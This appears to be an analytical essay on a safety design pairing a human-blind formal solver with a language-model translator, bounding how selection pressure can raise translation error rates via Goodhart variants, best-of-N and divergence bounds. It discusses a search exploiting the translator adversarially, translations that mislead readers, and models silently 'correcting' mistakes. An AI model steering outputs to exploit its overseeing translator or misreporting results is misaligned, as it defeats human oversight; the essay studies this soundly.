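# Optimization pressure from a superhuman solver on the language model that translates its outputs

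## The solver, the translator and the outputs it gets wrong

One design for safer artificial intelligence splits the work between two systems. A solver works only on formal problems, searching for proofs, designs or programs that score well on a criterion written in a formal language. A translator, an ordinary large language model, puts the solver's results into plain language. The solver may be far beyond human ability at its task, but its developers give it no data about people and it has no model of them. The translator was trained on an enormous amount of human writing and does none of the searching.

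Like every language model, the translator sometimes gets a meaning wrong. Its developers can test it and find that such errors are rare, but that finding may not hold for the outputs that a superhuman search picks out.

Suppose someone asks, in ordinary words, whether a bridge of a certain type can stand up to every load in a given range. The translator, or a human specialist, rewrites the question as a formal statement, and the solver searches for something that satisfies it. A program called a formal checker accepts the result only if every step of its proof follows from stated rules. The translator then puts the accepted output into prose, and a reader who usually cannot follow the formal version acts on the prose. Ranta's *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) sketches nearly the same workflow for mathematicians. The last step, translating formal language back into ordinary language, is called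 informalization. Ranta would use a rule-based program for this step because language models can "hallucinate" there, whereas the solver-translator design uses a language model.

The 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models* gives three reasons to keep a system like the solver human-blind, that is, without data about people or a model of them. It argues that a system with accurate models of people is already close to one that manipulates them, that the worst consequences of a software bug depend on what the system has learned about human preferences, and that people can audit a result more independently when no model of their approval helped produce it. The essay also concedes that a human-blind system is hard to put to good use, and the translator can be read as an attempt to address this.

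### What a formal checker guarantees

The best-known checker today is a small core program called the kernel, which is part of Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs as code. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, Lean isolates the kernel and makes users' definitions pass through a minimal kernel language, so that people have to trust only a small part of the system in order to trust the whole.

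When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms that the file declares or imports. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates this from the question of what the statement means, and describes increasingly strict checks. The simplest is a pair of blue marks in the editor. A stricter one lists the axioms a proof relies on, which exposes any gap the author has filled with the keyword `sorry`. The strictest uses a tool called comparator, which builds the proof in a sandbox and confirms that the theorem matches one that somebody wrote beforehand in a trusted file. The manual recommends this for protection against malicious proofs, among which it includes unreviewed AI-generated ones. Even then, users must assume, among other things, that the trusted statement contains no mistake. None of these checks covers the English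 text that a translator produces afterwards.

A small example shows how much can go wrong in that gap. It adapts a statement that Ranta uses to show one proposition in several languages:

```
theorem prop110 (a c : Int) (h : Odd a ∧ Odd c) :
    ∀ b : Int, Even (a * b + b * c)
```

The first line introduces two integers, *a* and *c*, and a hypothesis *h* that both are odd. The second line is the claim that *ab* + *bc* is even for every integer *b*. The claim is true because *ab* + *bc* equals *b*(*a* + *c*), and the sum of two odd numbers is even. The kernel would accept a proof based on this argument.

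Now suppose the translator writes, "For all integers *a*, *b* and *c*, the number *ab* + *bc* is even." This sentence omits the hypothesis and is false, since *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *c* = 2 gives 3. The reader now believes something untrue, even though the report that a machine verified the theorem is truthful. A spot check may not help much. The false sentence fails only when *b* is odd and exactly one of *a* and *c* is odd, which is a quarter of the odd-even combinations, so a reader who tries three random triples has about a 42 per cent chance of finding no counterexample.

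Swapping two quantifiers can do more harm in engineering than in arithmetic. "For every fault there is a restart procedure that clears it" and "there is a restart procedure that clears every fault" use almost the same words in a different order. An operator who believes the second will install only one procedure.

Prose and formal proof have already differed in prominent work. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can blow up in finite time, and published Lean code alongside the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a solution up to order *m* by the derivatives of the input function up to order *m* + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives of the input up to order *m* + 5, so it supports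 only a weaker bound. The proofs also use different series at that point, with the paper's decaying with the third power of frequency and the code's with the fourth.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution to the problem, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the theorem is probably true, but the lemma as printed has no certificate.

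Most of Bastounis and colleagues' examples translate prose into Lean, the opposite direction from the translator's last step. In one example, a user gave a chatbot a faulty argument about a cubic polynomial, which swapped the multiplicities of its two roots, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a correct proof that compiled. The checker had certified this repaired argument, but the user's original was still wrong.

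### The nearest existing systems

No deployed system matches the design exactly, though several have most of its parts. AxiomProver, a system under development at Axiom Math, fills the solver's role. Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026), in *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups*, gave it a natural-language statement of an open conjecture in algebra, a one-line instruction to state and prove the conjecture in Lean, and the Lean version to use. AxiomProver returned a formal statement and a complete formal proof. The human authors then did the translator's job by writing the paper without AI.

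*AIProver* (2026) gives that job to a language model. The model receives the source code of a Lean theorem and is prompted to write a plan, starting with its understanding of the theorem in its own words, and then a precise statement and proof in English. In *Magenta* (2026), a second language model checks the other end of the process, judging whether a formal statement preserves the original question, including its hypotheses and quantifiers. It is instructed not to solve the problem or correct the mathematics, so a wrong answer passes if the formal statement encodes it faithfully. This division of labour is sensible because the kernel can catch a wrong answer but not a change to the question.

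The largest case so far is the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, and the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes both the code and the printed proof as too long for people to check. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of formal mathematics, ran several independent checkers and certified both the statement and the proof. ASCII.jp's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か* reports that two comparison tools also confirmed that the theorem in the code matches Mathlib's standard definition of the hypothesis.

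This case is about as favourable as they get. People had fixed the formal statement in advance, so nobody needs a translator to learn what Alpöge proved. It is harder to understand why the result is true. Alpöge published a four-page note with the code and says he intends to rewrite the argument in a more readable form.

These systems differ from the design in two ways. First, their solvers are usually language models trained on human text, which contains many examples of how people write and what they find convincing, so they are far from human-blind. Second, the solvers differ in how much they can choose. In the mathematical cases, a person has chosen the question and the solver mostly chooses the proof. A solver that returns a bridge, a program or a new definition can choose much more.

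Lean's documentation for comparator illustrates that extra room. In its example, a challenge requires a proposition equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis but leaves the proposition's definition open. A solution can define the proposition as the Riemann Hypothesis and prove the equivalence in one step, and the kernel accepts it. A translator could accurately report that the solver had found an equivalent condition and proved the equivalence, but this would mislead the reader.

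### Failure region, failure rate and pressure

The *failure region*, written *F*, is the set of inputs that the translator renders with a materially wrong meaning. An error is material if it would change what a sensible reader believes or does. Omitting that *a* and *c* are odd is a material error, but using a clumsy synonym is not. The derivative missing from the Navier–Stokes lemma is a borderline case because it hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether solutions blow up but matters a good deal to someone who wants to reuse the lemma.

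Suppose the translator's developers test it on formal outputs drawn from some distribution *D*. The *base failure rate* is the probability that a draw from *D* lands in the failure region:

ε = P(*x* ∈ *F*), for *x* drawn from *D*.

If ε is one in ten thousand, the translator has a one in ten thousand chance of getting a random draw from *D* wrong. This rate depends on *D* as well as on the translator, so choosing outputs in a different way can change it even when the translator and its failure region stay the same.

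*Optimization pressure* is the degree to which a search favours high-scoring outputs over typical ones. In the simplest picture, a solver draws *n* candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score. There is no pressure when *n* = 1, and the pressure grows with *n*. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) instead use a threshold that admits only candidates scoring at least *c*, so a higher *c* means more pressure. A superhuman solver would presumably construct its outputs instead of drawing them at random, but the effect is similar for this purpose because it produces outputs that ordinary sampling almost never would.

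### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. AI safety researchers use his name for a more general pattern, in which a search maximizes a measurable proxy *M* instead of the real goal *G* and the link between the two breaks down. Here *M* is the solver's formal score, and *G* is the value of what the reader understands. The translator's accuracy is part of the link. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms by which such a link can fail.

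The mildest form is *regressional*. If *M* equals *G* plus some noise, selecting for a high *M* selects for both high *G* and high noise, so *G* is predictably lower than *M* suggests. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this effect stays weak when the errors follow a normal distribution. When they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, *M* and *G* become negatively correlated among the top scores. For the solver and its translator, the worry is that whatever adds the last few points to an output's score also makes the output harder to put into words. If score and difficulty of translation are unrelated, this kind of selection doesn't change the failure rate.

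*Extremal* failures occur when conditions move outside the familiar range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance. Similarly, the solver's best output may exceed what a translator can handle reliably, even if the translator has passed its tests on textbook-sized theorems. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, find this variant especially worrying because it may not show up under weak optimization.

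In the *causal* variant, someone intervenes on a feature that was correlated with success but did not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If long answers tend to be good because they are informative, a system that learns to reward length will get longer answers but not better ones. Developers of a translator could make the same mistake. Suppose they notice in tests that short statements are translated correctly, so they add brevity to the solver's score. The solver could then shorten its statements by packing the content into dense definitions, which the translator handles no better than before.

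In an *adversarial* failure, an agent with its own aims works against the measure. Here, the solver, or something inside its search, would select outputs because the translator gets them wrong, which seems to require information about the translator. The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* were not expected to capture such effects, because the models of 2022 were too weak for adversarial strategies, and the paper warns against extrapolating its results to stronger models. Demski and Garrabrant add that a sufficiently rich search space is bound to contain some elements that carry out adversarial strategies, whether or not anyone put them there.

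On their account, the variants tend to appear in sequence as optimization gets stronger, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. Success against the early ones is therefore poor evidence about the later ones. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use and, more tentatively, that it refers to agents while at least two of the other categories are statistical. That distinction is useful for analyzing a human-blind solver, though, because the other three mechanisms can operate without any agent that takes the translator into account.

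### The puzzle

The reassuring argument for the design is that the solver cannot favor outputs that the translator will get wrong. The solver's score has no term for the translator, and the solver has never processed a sentence of English, so it cannot distinguish those outputs from the ones the translator will get right. The translator should therefore get the solver's outputs wrong at the base failure rate ε, as it does any others.

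The problem is the phrase "as they fall on any others". Developers estimate ε from usual outputs, largely ones whose meaning somebody could check, but people build strong searches to find unusual ones. If the features that make an output score well also make it hard for a language model to describe, the search's outputs can land in the failure region without anything steering them there. Whether those features overlap depends on the formal problem and the translator's training, so keeping the solver ignorant of people does not rule this out.

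## How selection weakens a failure rate measured by testing

Developers of a good translator will usually get their value of ε from a test that found no failures. They draw *n* formal outputs independently from the test distribution *D*, ask experts to compare each translation with its original, and find no material error. This result limits how large ε can plausibly be, but it doesn't show that ε is zero.

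If the true failure rate is ε, the chance of *n* clean translations in a row is (1 − ε)^n. This falls to 5 per cent when ε is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A translator with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing, so statisticians call 3/*n* the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval. This is known as the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. By that rule, 300 operations without a complication are compatible with a complication rate of up to 1 per cent.

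If experts find no material errors in 30,000 tests of a translator, the tests put its failure rate ε below about 1 in 10,000, provided the experts notice every material error. If they notice only half, the limit rises to about 2 in 10,000.

The calculation also assumes that every test came from *D*, but the solver's outputs do not come from *D*. Suppose the developers sort their 30,000 test items by the solver's formal score. The top 1 per cent contains 300 items, and 300 tests without a failure put the failure rate for that group below 1 in 100. The top 0.01 per cent contains only three. A translator that failed on 63 per cent of such outputs would still get all three right one time in twenty, so the test provides almost no information about its failure rate on them. A strong solver's outputs would score in this top range or above it.

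### The amplification factor

Write *Q* for the distribution of the outputs that the solver actually delivers. For each output *x*, the *density ratio* *w*(*x*) = *Q*(*x*)/*D*(*x*) measures how much more often the solver produces *x* than the test did. A ratio of 50 means fifty times as often. The failure rate on the solver's outputs is the total probability that *Q* gives to the failure region *F*, and replacing *Q*(*x*) with *w*(*x*)*D*(*x*) gives:

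P(*x* ∈ *F*), for *x* drawn from *Q* = sum of *w*(*x*)*D*(*x*) over *F* = ε × (average of *w* inside *F*).

The average weights each output in *F* by its probability under *D*. Selection multiplies the base failure rate by this average, the *amplification factor*.

Suppose 1 per cent of the test items are contorted statements with deeply nested definitions. The translator gets 1 in 100 of these wrong and makes no other mistakes, so the measured failure rate ε is 1 in 10,000. Now suppose contorted statements tend to score well, and half of the solver's outputs are contorted. If the solver's contorted statements otherwise have the same distribution as those in the test, each is fifty times as common in its outputs as in the test. The failure rate rises to 1 in 200, although the translator hasn't changed and the solver has no information about the translator.

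The density ratio averages 1 over *D*, so a solver that produces some outputs more often must produce others less often. The amplification factor can therefore exceed 1 only if the solver favours, for whatever reason, outputs that the translator gets wrong. If high-scoring outputs are instead unusually easy to put into words, the factor drops below 1 and selection makes the translator more reliable.

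The derivation fails if the solver produces outputs that have zero probability under *D*. The ratio's denominator is then zero, and no number of tests on *D* can bound the failure rate on those outputs.

### How far best-of-N selection can go

In best-of-*N* selection, the simplest kind of optimization pressure, the solver draws *N* random samples from *D* and keeps the highest-scoring one.

The winner can lie in the failure region only if at least one of the *N* candidates does. All of them miss it with probability (1 − ε)^N, so the failure rate after selection is at most

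1 − (1 − ε)^N.

If ε is 1 in 10,000, this ceiling is about 1 per cent for *N* = 100, 4 per cent for *N* = 400 and 63 per cent for *N* = 10,000. It passes 50 per cent at roughly 6,900 candidates. The solver reaches the ceiling if every output in the failure region outscores every output outside it, because a single bad candidate is then enough for a bad output to be selected.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the distribution of the winner from its rank. If a fraction *u* of *D* scores below some output, then all *N* candidates score below that output with probability u^N. When there are no ties, differentiating gives N × u^(N−1) as the ratio of the winner's density to that of *D*. For *N* = 400, this ratio exceeds 1 only in the top 1.5 per cent of scores, so selection makes only those outputs more likely. The ratio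 approaches 400 at the top, and the amplification factor can never exceed *N*. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and *N* is 400, the largest possible factor is about 392.

While *N*ε is small, the ceiling is close to *N*ε. The rule of three gives ε as 3/*n*, so the ceiling is about 3*N*/*n*. Keeping it below 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 clean tests per candidate. A solver that picks the best of 10,000 candidates would require 3 million tests. One whose search is as selective as picking the best of a billion would require 300 billion, more than any group of experts could check.

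These figures are pessimistic because they combine the upper limit for ε with the worst possible overlap. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious 95 per cent limits may backfire when people use them in further calculations, and recommends using the whole range of plausible rates instead. Someone who began by treating every value of ε as equally likely, and then saw 30,000 clean tests, would put the worst-case failure probability for *N* = 10,000 at 25 per cent, compared with 63 per cent from the upper limit. The lower figure is still 2,500 times the advertised rate. The paper favours a prior based on actual knowledge, in this case of translators, which could move the figure either way.

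### When the checker only accepts or rejects

A formal checker doesn't rank the proofs it accepts. A simple model of a solver that uses such a checker draws candidates from *D* until the checker accepts one. If the checker accepts a fraction *p* of candidates, the density ratio is 1/*p* for accepted outputs and zero for the rest. The failure rate among accepted outputs can then be as high as ε/*p*, or 100 per cent once *p* is no larger than ε.

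The selection pressure now depends on how difficult the problem is. If 1 candidate in 400 passes, the ceiling on the failure rate among accepted outputs is 4 per cent. If 1 in 10,000 passes, every accepted output could lie in the failure region without contradicting the test. Testers can remove this factor by drawing their test items from accepted outputs. But those outputs would have to come from problems that somebody had already solved, which are likely to be easier than the problems people want a superhuman solver for.

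Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyses a training method based on the same operation. Developers collect a model's attempts, keep the successful ones and train the model to imitate them. Russo proves that the exact form of this method never lowers the success rate, and describes it as unable to cause dangerous distribution shift. The guarantee covers only success by the criterion used to select the attempts, which does not include the accuracy of a later translation. A solver can therefore prove more theorems after each round while a translator misdescribes a growing share of its proofs.

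### Why the measure of pressure matters

People who train language models seldom describe optimization pressure as a number of candidates. They usually measure how far the optimized model has moved from the original, or base, model, and the standard measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. It is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the optimized model's own outputs:

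KL(*Q* ‖ *D*) = sum of *Q*(*x*) × ln *w*(*x*).

With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A less common measure, the *chi-squared divergence*, is the variance of the density ratio over *D*. Both are zero when the solver's outputs have the same distribution as the test's.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives upper bounds on several such measures under best-of-*N* selection. The KL divergence is at most ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, and the chi-squared divergence is at most (*N* − 1)²/(2*N* − 1). For *N* = 400, these bounds are 4.99 nats and 199.25, and the bound on *total variation distance*, the largest change in the probability of any set of outputs, is about 0.983.

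If a developer knows one of these numbers but not how the solver selects its outputs, the highest failure rate they can't rule out depends heavily on which number they know. The table gives this maximum for two base failure rates, using a round 5 nats for KL.

| What the developer knows | Ceiling if ε is 1 in 10,000 | Ceiling if ε is 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance is at most 0.983 | 98.3% | 98.3% |
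| KL divergence is at most 5 nats | 61.5% | 41.1% |
| Chi-squared divergence is at most 199.25 | 14.1% | 1.4% |
| The solver picks the best of 400 candidates | 3.9% | 0.04% |

A KL divergence limit of 5 nats, which is about the divergence produced by best-of-400 selection, allows a solver to put 61.5 per cent of its outputs in a region that contained only 1 in 10,000 test outputs. Such outputs are 6,150 times as common as in the test, but the logarithm of 6,150 is only 8.7. Multiplying by 0.615 gives about 5.4 nats, and the solver's lower density everywhere else brings the total down to 5. The same solver has a chi-squared divergence of about 3,780, because chi-squared grows with the square of the ratio, so a chi-squared limit of 199 would rule it out.

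The chi-squared ceiling follows from the earlier derivation. The increase in the failure rate equals the covariance, under *D*, between the density ratio and an indicator that is 1 inside *F* and 0 outside. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The variance of the indicator is ε(1 − ε), and the variance of the ratio is the chi-squared divergence χ², so

failure rate after selection ≤ ε + √(χ² × ε(1 − ε)).

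With χ² = 199.25 and ε = 0.0001, the square root is about 0.141.

The right-hand column of the table shows how much extra testing helps. Reducing ε from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 takes a hundred times as many clean tests, 3 million instead of 30,000. The best-of-400 ceiling then falls by a factor of almost a hundred, the chi-squared ceiling by a factor of ten, and the KL ceiling by only a third.

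Russo proves the general pattern for a model that chooses among actions, one of which starts with a small probability δ. Under a fixed limit on the chi-squared divergence, the highest probability the model can give the rare action shrinks in proportion to √δ. Under a fixed limit on the KL divergence, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/log(1/δ), which is far slower. The result applies directly to a translator if the failure region is treated as the rare action. If a developer relies on a KL limit, making errors rarer does very little to lower the highest failure probability the translator can reach.

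KL is the measure developers are most likely to have, because reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly includes a KL penalty to keep a model near its base. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty also fails to contain heavy-tailed errors in the reward. A limit on the density ratio itself would be much stronger. Quantilizers have such a limit because they choose at random from a top-scoring fraction of candidates.

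*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under its assumptions and in the limit, best-of-*N* produces nearly the same outputs as the best possible reinforcement learning with a KL limit. This makes best-of-*N* more relevant to other kinds of optimization than it looks, but it is still an imperfect stand-in for them. Two distributions can be close overall and still differ by a large factor on a set that contains 1 output in 10,000. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also multiplies the probability of each output by an exponential function of its score, so *N* no longer caps the factor by which that probability can grow.

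Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL formula for best-of-*N*, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. This helps the developer, because selection can add less pressure than the formula implies. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Drawing more candidates makes the better one almost certain to be selected, but the divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to turn up twice among the candidates. So if a formal problem has few solutions and the solver's first attempts often find the best one, further search adds little pressure, although such a problem doesn't need a superhuman solver.

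### What the ceilings leave open

The ceilings are only the highest failure rates consistent with what the developers have measured. Nothing so far implies that a solver's outputs will concentrate in the failure region. If score and translation error are independent, the failure rate stays at ε for any *N*.

In cases between independence and the worst case, the actual rate depends on how often the translator fails on the highest-scoring outputs. Suppose it fails on 1 in 1,000 of the top 1 per cent, ten times the average rate, and the failure rate is constant within that group. With 100 candidates, the winner comes from the group 63 per cent of the time, and the overall rate is 6.7 in 10,000. With 10,000 candidates, the winner is almost always from the group, so the rate is 1 in 1,000. Drawing more candidates does not raise it further, even though the general ceiling at *N* = 10,000 is 63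 per cent. A defender of the design can therefore accept everything above and still argue that the amplification will be small, but would have to show that the translator handles top-scoring outputs about as well as ordinary ones.

Independence may not hold exactly. Kwa and colleagues prove that optimizing an imperfect reward leads to good outcomes when its errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, but they add that independence "seems to be violated in practice". They were writing about errors in the score of a language model's answers, whereas the errors here arise after the solver has finished, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Still, independence is a precise condition, and nobody designs a formal criterion or trains a translator to meet it.

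Developers could look for a relation between score and error in their test data, but that relation can change at scores they haven't sampled. Russo gives a small example with a hundred options. Ninety-nine have an average reward of 0.5 but often yield close to 0 or close to 1, and one reliably yields about 0.9. A selector keeps only the trials whose reward exceeds some threshold, then imitates the choices that produced them. As the threshold rises, this at first favours the reliable option, and performance improves. At very high thresholds it favours the volatile options, which occasionally yield almost 1, and performance falls below where it started.

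Anyone who stopped at a moderate threshold would have concluded that stricter selection was safe. A translator could show the same reversal. The next-to-best designs might be unusually tidy and easy to describe, while the best depend on an interaction between parts that is hard to express briefly in ordinary language.

### Solvers with no base distribution

All of these ceilings compare the solver with a distribution that the developers can test. For a theorem prover built from a language model, that distribution is the model's output before optimization. The developers can sample from it and test the translator on the samples. They can also calculate the probability of any given output under both the old model and the new one. Russo points out that the chi-squared divergence in his setting requires only these probabilities along successful runs that the developers already have.

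A human-blind solver trained from scratch builds its outputs through search, and there may never have been an unoptimized version that produced meaningful designs or proofs. The testers would then have to use some other collection, such as textbook theorems or the outputs of a weaker solver. Nobody could calculate how often the process behind that collection would have produced the new solver's latest design, so the density ratio and any equivalent value of *N* would be unknown.

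The developers could simply choose a base distribution, such as strings of random symbols. The mathematics would then apply, but it would give no useful guarantee. A particular design written in 1,000 binary digits has a probability of 1 in 2^1000 if each digit is chosen by a coin flip, so a solver that reliably finds it has an enormous density ratio, and every upper limit on the failure rate given above is effectively 100 per cent. The developers would also learn nothing they wanted to know from testing the translator on random strings. A distribution closer to the solver's real outputs gives smaller ratios, but the closest one available may be the outputs themselves.

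The ceiling for such a solver may therefore be unknowable, though not necessarily high. The translator might be perfectly reliable on everything the solver produces, but a clean test on some other distribution isn't evidence of that reliability unless an argument connects the two distributions.

### How much the solver learns about the translator

A different bound avoids the density ratio by limiting how much information about the translator can reach the solver, and it holds no matter how hard the solver searches. It comes from statistics, where analysts often test a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it, so the hypothesis fits that data better than it fits new data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed how to limit this error by counting the bits that an analyst has learned from the data. This was part of a method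 for reusing a holdout set, which is data reserved for a final check.

Here the translator takes the place of the data and the solver takes the place of the analyst. Suppose the solver's output depends on the translator only through a message of *k* bits, such as a record of which translations readers accepted, with one bit per verdict. For each of the 2^k possible messages, consider the output the solver would produce if that message were fixed in advance, without reference to the translator. Assume that the translator gets each of these outputs wrong with probability at most β. The probability is over the translators that training might have produced, since chance variation in training affects where the failure region lies.

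The real message does depend on the translator, and at worst it steers the solver to whichever of the 2^k outputs the translator gets wrong. But this can only happen if the translator gets at least one of them wrong. Adding up the probabilities for all of them gives

probability of failure ≤ 2^k × β.

If β is one in a million, 10 bits of feedback raise the upper limit on the failure probability to about 0.1 per cent, since 2^10 is 1,024. With 19 bits the limit is 52 per cent. With 20 bits it exceeds 100 per cent, so no guarantee remains. Twenty yes-or-no verdicts can supply 20 bits, and the bits add up over every round of feedback that influences the solver.

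The bound is a worst case, like the ceilings for best-of-*N*. Most sets of twenty verdicts would contain little information about where the translator fails, and a solver could use that information only through a search process that somehow benefits from the translator's failures. The bound guarantees safety when *k* is small but is uninformative when *k* is large.

How one counts the bits also matters. The *mutual information* between the translator and the message measures how much the message reveals about the translator on average. Dwork and colleagues show that even when this average is limited to *k* bits, the failure probability can still be as high as *k* / (2 log₂(1/β)). For 10 bits and a β of one in a million, that is about 25 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent under the stricter count.

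Suppose the solver gets no message three times in four, and otherwise gets a 20-bit message that identifies a failing output exactly. The average is only 5 bits, but a quarter of the outputs fail. A KL limit has the same weakness, because mutual information is a KL divergence, and both averages allow a large effect that happens only some of the time. Dwork and colleagues define a stricter quantity, *max-information*, which limits how much any message can change the probability of any dataset, and the factor of 2^k holds for that quantity.

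### Why β is harder to establish than ε

If 3 million tests produce no failures, we can conclude that ε is below one in a million, but we can't use that value for β. The tests measure how often one finished translator fails on outputs drawn from *D*, whereas β in the bound is the probability of failure on the output that the solver would choose after all its optimization, given a fixed message. If the solver favours outputs that are hard to translate, β may be far larger than ε even before any feedback has reached the solver.

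The assumption also has to hold for every message, including those that no tester sent. Suppose some unusual pattern of reader verdicts would lead the solver to a notation that the translator always misreads. A thousand trials with ordinary feedback could still show no failures. The proof adds up a failure probability for each possible message, so it has to include that pattern, which might be the real feedback.

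There seem to be two ways to get a value for β. One is to test the translator on outputs from the optimized solver, over the full range of messages it might receive. The number of possible messages doubles with each bit, so this soon becomes impractical. Experts would also have to understand the solver's best outputs well enough to spot a bad translation. The other way is to argue that score and translation error are independent for this solver, whatever feedback it has received. In that case β can be as small as ε, provided that ε comes from a suitable test.

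If the solver is strictly human-blind and has no feedback channel, *k* is zero and the bound reduces to β. Having no information about the translator prevents feedback from multiplying the failure probability, but it does not reduce β to ε.

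## How solver outputs could reach the failure region without feedback

Suppose the solver never receives the translator's text or readers' reactions, and its developers don't adjust it after seeing translations. Its outputs then depend only on the formal problem, its search procedure and chance.

### The independence argument

The translator's failure region depends on its training text, its architecture and the random numbers used in training, none of which influenced the solver. A search can exploit a weakness only if the weakness affects the score, and the solver gets the same score whether or not the translator later describes its output correctly. A stronger search finds outputs that score higher on the formal criterion, but it has no more information about the translator than a weaker search does.

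Let *f*(*x*) be the probability, over all the translators that training might have produced, that the translator gets output *x* wrong. Because nothing connects the solver to the particular translator in use, the failure rate on the solver's outputs is the average of *f* over *Q*, the distribution of outputs the solver delivers. If *f* has the same value everywhere, that average equals ε however hard the solver searches.

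This is correct for errors that arise by chance in a single training run. One translator might confuse two symbols that another, trained with a different random seed, would distinguish. A solver without feedback can't target such errors, even with more optimization.

But *f* varies across outputs. Some formal outputs are hard for any model that learned to write from human text, and a solver can produce more of those without any information about the translator. Similarly, a teacher who has never met her students can't target one student's gaps, but the whole class makes more mistakes if she sets harder questions. The failure rate can therefore be far above ε even when the solver and the translator are statistically independent. The safety of the design depends on which outputs cause language models to make errors and on whether strong searches produce those outputs.

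### Where language models make errors

Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks*, generated random logical formulas and asked a language model to put each one into English. They then cleared the model's context and asked the model to turn the English back into a formula. A theorem prover checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. Accuracy fell as the formulas gained operators such as "and" and "not". On formulas with more than 20 operators, none of the 17 models tested preserved the meaning more than half the time. Real formal specifications often have hundreds of operators, according to the paper.

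In one of the errors, "neither" became "not both". The formula meant that propositions p11 and p8 are both false, but the English translation was "It is not the case that both proposition p11 and proposition p8 are true," which allows one of them to be true.

GPT-4o handled one set of formulas almost perfectly, even when they had dozens of operators. These formulas had a rigid format, with short "or" clauses joined by "and". Karia and colleagues had tuned their prompts on that format, which may have helped. Still, the contrast with the other formulas suggests that irregular nesting causes more trouble than length.

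The round trip combines the errors of both directions, so these figures overstate the failure rate of informalization alone. They also come from 2024 models. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two early reasoning models, did not preserve meaning reliably either, but nobody seems to have published the same curve for the frontier models of 2026.

Errors also cluster on unexpected inputs. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which language models translate students' linear algebra proofs into Lean and then describe the result in English. Experts judged that the system misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, so the error rate was about eleven times as high for incorrect steps. Most of these errors arose in the translation into Lean. In twelve cases, a model silently corrected a small mistake, such as a missing transpose, because the statement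 would not compile otherwise.

Another experiment, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026), changed a number or a symbol in problems from two standard mathematics collections and gave the altered versions to four theorem provers. The provers restored the original number in 17 to 55 per cent of the outputs that the study could classify, depending on the prover and the collection. Presumably they had learned the usual version too well. These are small, specialized models working from prose to Lean, so the rates don't apply to a good translator. But a translator with the same tendency would do worst on a statement that differs from a famous theorem in only one place.

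### Outputs beyond the tested range

People want a superhuman solver for problems that nobody has solved, so its outputs may lie entirely outside the test distribution. Finding no failures in testing would then set no limit on the failure rate for those outputs, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

Length is the most obvious difference. The proof of a substantial theorem can require tens of thousands of lines of Lean, according to *FormaTheoria* (2026). Longer proofs are riskier to translate even if every step is equally easy. A translator that gets each step wrong with probability 0.35 per cent, independently of the others, makes at least one error in 3 per cent of ten-step proofs, half of 200-step proofs and 97 per cent of 1,000-step proofs.

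That calculation needs two qualifications. Many wrong steps would not change what a reader believes, and a reader who only wants to know what was proved needs just the theorem's statement, which may be one line long. Length therefore matters most when the output is a design or program that the reader wants described.

Searches also tend to produce strange outputs when the score does not discourage strangeness. Theorem provers trained by reinforcement learning are usually rewarded only for correctness, and *ProofOptimizer* (2025) describes their proofs as often "excessively long and inscrutable". Its system shortened one machine-found proof of a Putnam competition problem from 1,097 tokens to 76. The reward was the same for both versions, and a theorem has far more roundabout proofs than direct ones.

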